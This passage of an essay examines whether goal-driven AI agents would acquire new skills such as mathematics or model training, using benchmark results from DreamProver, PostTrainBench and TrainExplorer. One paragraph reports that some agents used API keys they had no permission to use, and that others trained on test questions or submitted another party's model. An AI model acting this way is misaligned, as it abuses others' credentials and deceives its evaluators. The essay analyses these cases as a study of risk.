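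Zhang and colleagues tested DreamProver on two subjects that Mathlib covers poorly, plane geometry and machine learning theory. The models on their own had 32 attempts at each problem and received the relevant axioms and theorems.

| Model | Learning theory, alone (of 122) | Learning theory, with DreamProver | Olympiad geometry, alone (of 19) | Olympiad geometry, with DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
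| GPT-5.3-Codex | 59 | 95 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 93 | 1 | 7 |

DreamProver could also split a test problem into parts, which the models alone were not set up to do, so the lemmas don't account for the whole gain. In a test on 154 inequalities that isolated the effect of the lemmas, DreamProver proved 104 with them and 55 with the same procedure but without them.

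When DreamProver made a single pass through the practice theorems and didn't group related claims, its collection of lemmas grew so large that the useful ones were hard to find. The collection didn't help, and DreamProver proved only 53 inequalities.

Most of the lemmas that DreamProver kept were well-known theorems, which the models had probably encountered in pretraining. DreamProver found these lemmas by practising, and its main achievement may have been to work out which known results to keep available. A person made a similar selection for AlphaEvolve, which failed to use Singer's construction until someone showed it the code.

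People still supplied the practice problems, about 100 for each subject in the tests on inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a research area may not have enough practice problems and suggest that the system could accumulate lemmas while it works on the real ones.

### Agents that train other models

Steps 2 to 6 require skill at AI research, which seems to be another specialism that the agent might lack, though one that would serve many goals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that is strong at AI research and uses that skill to give itself social skills. Such an AI could presumably give itself mathematical skills in the same way.

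*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current agents train other models. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a target test, internet access and one Nvidia H100 chip for ten hours. It had no starting code and had to find its own data and choose a training method. The benchmark used four models and seven tests, two of them mathematical.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a Google model to write short Python functions. The model initially solved none of 20 sample tasks. Claude collected about 203,000 training examples, but the first training run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The evaluation failed until Claude added a missing file. The model then scored 28.7%, and a final training run raised the score to 37.3%. Nearly all the problems Claude had to solve concerned software,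 data and time.

The table combines results from Rank and colleagues with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a system that uses separate agents to propose, run and analyse experiments. Scores are percentages averaged over the four models, and the first column gives a weighted score across the seven tests.

| Trained by | All seven tests | School word problems (GSM8K) | AIME 2025 |
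|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (pretrained models) | 7.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2 | 41.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (November 2026) | 36.2 | 69.5 | 7.5 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 (November 2026) | 39.0 | 78.5 | 11.4 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | 87.0 | 29.2 |

(The conference abstract of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent overall.)

Agents improved quickly during 2026 and came close to the developers on school arithmetic, but they remained far behind on the AIME. Claude Opus 4.6's 5.0% is no better than the 5.1% that the pretrained models scored with a few worked examples in their prompts, so its training may have added no mathematical ability.

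The comparison is harsh on the agents because the developers' models had thousands of GPU-hours of training. It also favours the agents, because each one trained its model for a single test, while the developers wanted a model that was good at everything. The agents did beat the developers on function calling, where a model must write a correct command for a piece of software. One agent raised a Google model's score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

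In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave an agent system more time. Over several weeks and without human help, it trained a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 0.86 in a public reasoning competition, where the best human entry scored 0.87.

Agents can also learn to train models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected records of stronger models doing this work and fine-tuned a Qwen model on 324 of the best sessions. The model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's score in the same set-up. Training can therefore supply the skill in steps 2 to 6, although here people organised the training.

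None of these agents has worked at AlphaProof's scale. If one TPU is roughly equal to one H100, AlphaProof's 80,000 TPU-days amount to about 192,000 ten-hour runs. People also told every agent to train a model and gave it a test to aim at. An agent whose goal was a proof would have to decide for itself that training was worthwhile.

Rank and colleagues found that some agents generated training data using API keys (passwords for paid services) that they had come across and had no permission to use. This resembles the Riemann story on a tiny scale. Other agents trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had trained. Those two tricks raise a benchmark score but would be useless to an agent trying to prove a new theorem.

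### When practice has no score

Lean can be used to reward practice on formal proofs, but no check as easy to run and as reliable exists for arguments in English or for the usefulness of new definitions. In building their practice tasks, Gao and colleagues removed those on which an AI judge's verdict varied substantially from one reading to the next.

An agent can sometimes replace its target with one that is checkable. It could look for a Lean proof even when an English one would be enough, or, when seeking an extremal object, look for both the object and a proof that no larger one exists. If the target is mistranslated, passing the check would not show that the original goal was met.

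Some precise goals have no such replacement. One example is finding a program that runs longest among all programs up to a given length that eventually stop. No single method can do this for every length, because it would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. The thesis doesn't cover this goal, just as it doesn't cover Arbital's example about the universe's hash.

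Being able to check answers easily isn't enough either. Checking an AIME answer only requires comparing two numbers, yet the AIME was among the tests where agents made the least progress.

### When there is no proof to find

One of the 90 theorems in Srinivasan and Patawar's test was false. Judging by its label, it claims that a word which isn't a repetition of a shorter word has no period smaller than its own length. The word "aba" is a counterexample, since it isn't a repetition of a shorter word but has three letters and period 2. Kimi K2.6 identified the theorem as false and therefore gave no proof. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not identify the error and used up their attempts.

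An agent can guard against trying to prove a false statement by searching for a disproof at the same time, as AlphaProof does. But if the axioms neither prove nor refute the statement, both searches run forever. For example, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can't settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so mathematicians know to stop looking for a proof from those axioms. No procedure can detect every such statement, so an agent could keep learning and buying computers to search for a proof that doesn't exist.

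This limits learning, but it doesn't connect intelligence to particular goals. An agent that wanted the proof for money would be just as stuck, and it would stop sooner only because it has other uses for its resources. An agent that wants only the proof may never stop, so an unprovable target is the most worrying version of the Riemann story.

### When the problem needs a new idea

The evidence is thinnest for problems that need new concepts. LAMP's definitions came from people, while DreamProver invents lemmas but uses definitions it already has. Both could build on their own results. Srinivasan and Patawar point out that adding LAMP's 87 proofs to their library would expand it from 93 entries to as many as 180, but a larger library of lemmas might still lack a concept needed to prove a hard theorem.

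Supporters of the argument can point out that human brains didn't evolve to prove theorems, yet people who wanted money, fame or an answer used them to invent calculus and group theory. This shows that general learners can create mathematical concepts, and can do so for many different motives. But the process can take centuries and a great many people, so the ability to learn mathematics may be of little use to an agent with a limited budget.

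### When the agent can't tell what to study

Step 3 assumes that the agent can estimate which kind of learning will help. For olympiad problems, it can look at past results, but an old open problem may have none, and the useful branch of mathematics may look irrelevant until somebody has used it.

Current agents handle this kind of uncertainty badly even when training small models. In the *TrainExplorer* experiments, Anthropic's Claude Code switched to a different training strategy in only 9.5% of cases and otherwise adjusted its first choice. Gao and colleagues saw frontier models repeatedly change training settings without examining the trained model's errors.

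Before any training, TrainExplorer reduces the problem by having an agent go through a library drawn from more than 300 papers and list strategies that might suit the task. The system then changes one component at a time to show which changes helped. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases. With one of the small models, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the reading stage and 34.2 without the one-change rule. Knowing what other people have tried is ordinary world knowledge, and here it improved the choice of what to learn.

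An agent that has no idea which line of study is best can divide its time equally among them. If there are ten and one of them works, the agent needs at most ten times as long as if it had known which to choose. That delay is tolerable with ten options but far too long with a list as long as the one in Levin's search, so the agent needs some way to shorten the list.

An agent trying to prove a theorem can use its progress on easier, related problems as a learning signal, because it can measure that progress long before it proves the theorem. AlphaProof does this when it trains on variants of a target problem. The signal is imperfect because an agent could get steadily better at every variant it can think of while the theorem depends on something that none of them involves.
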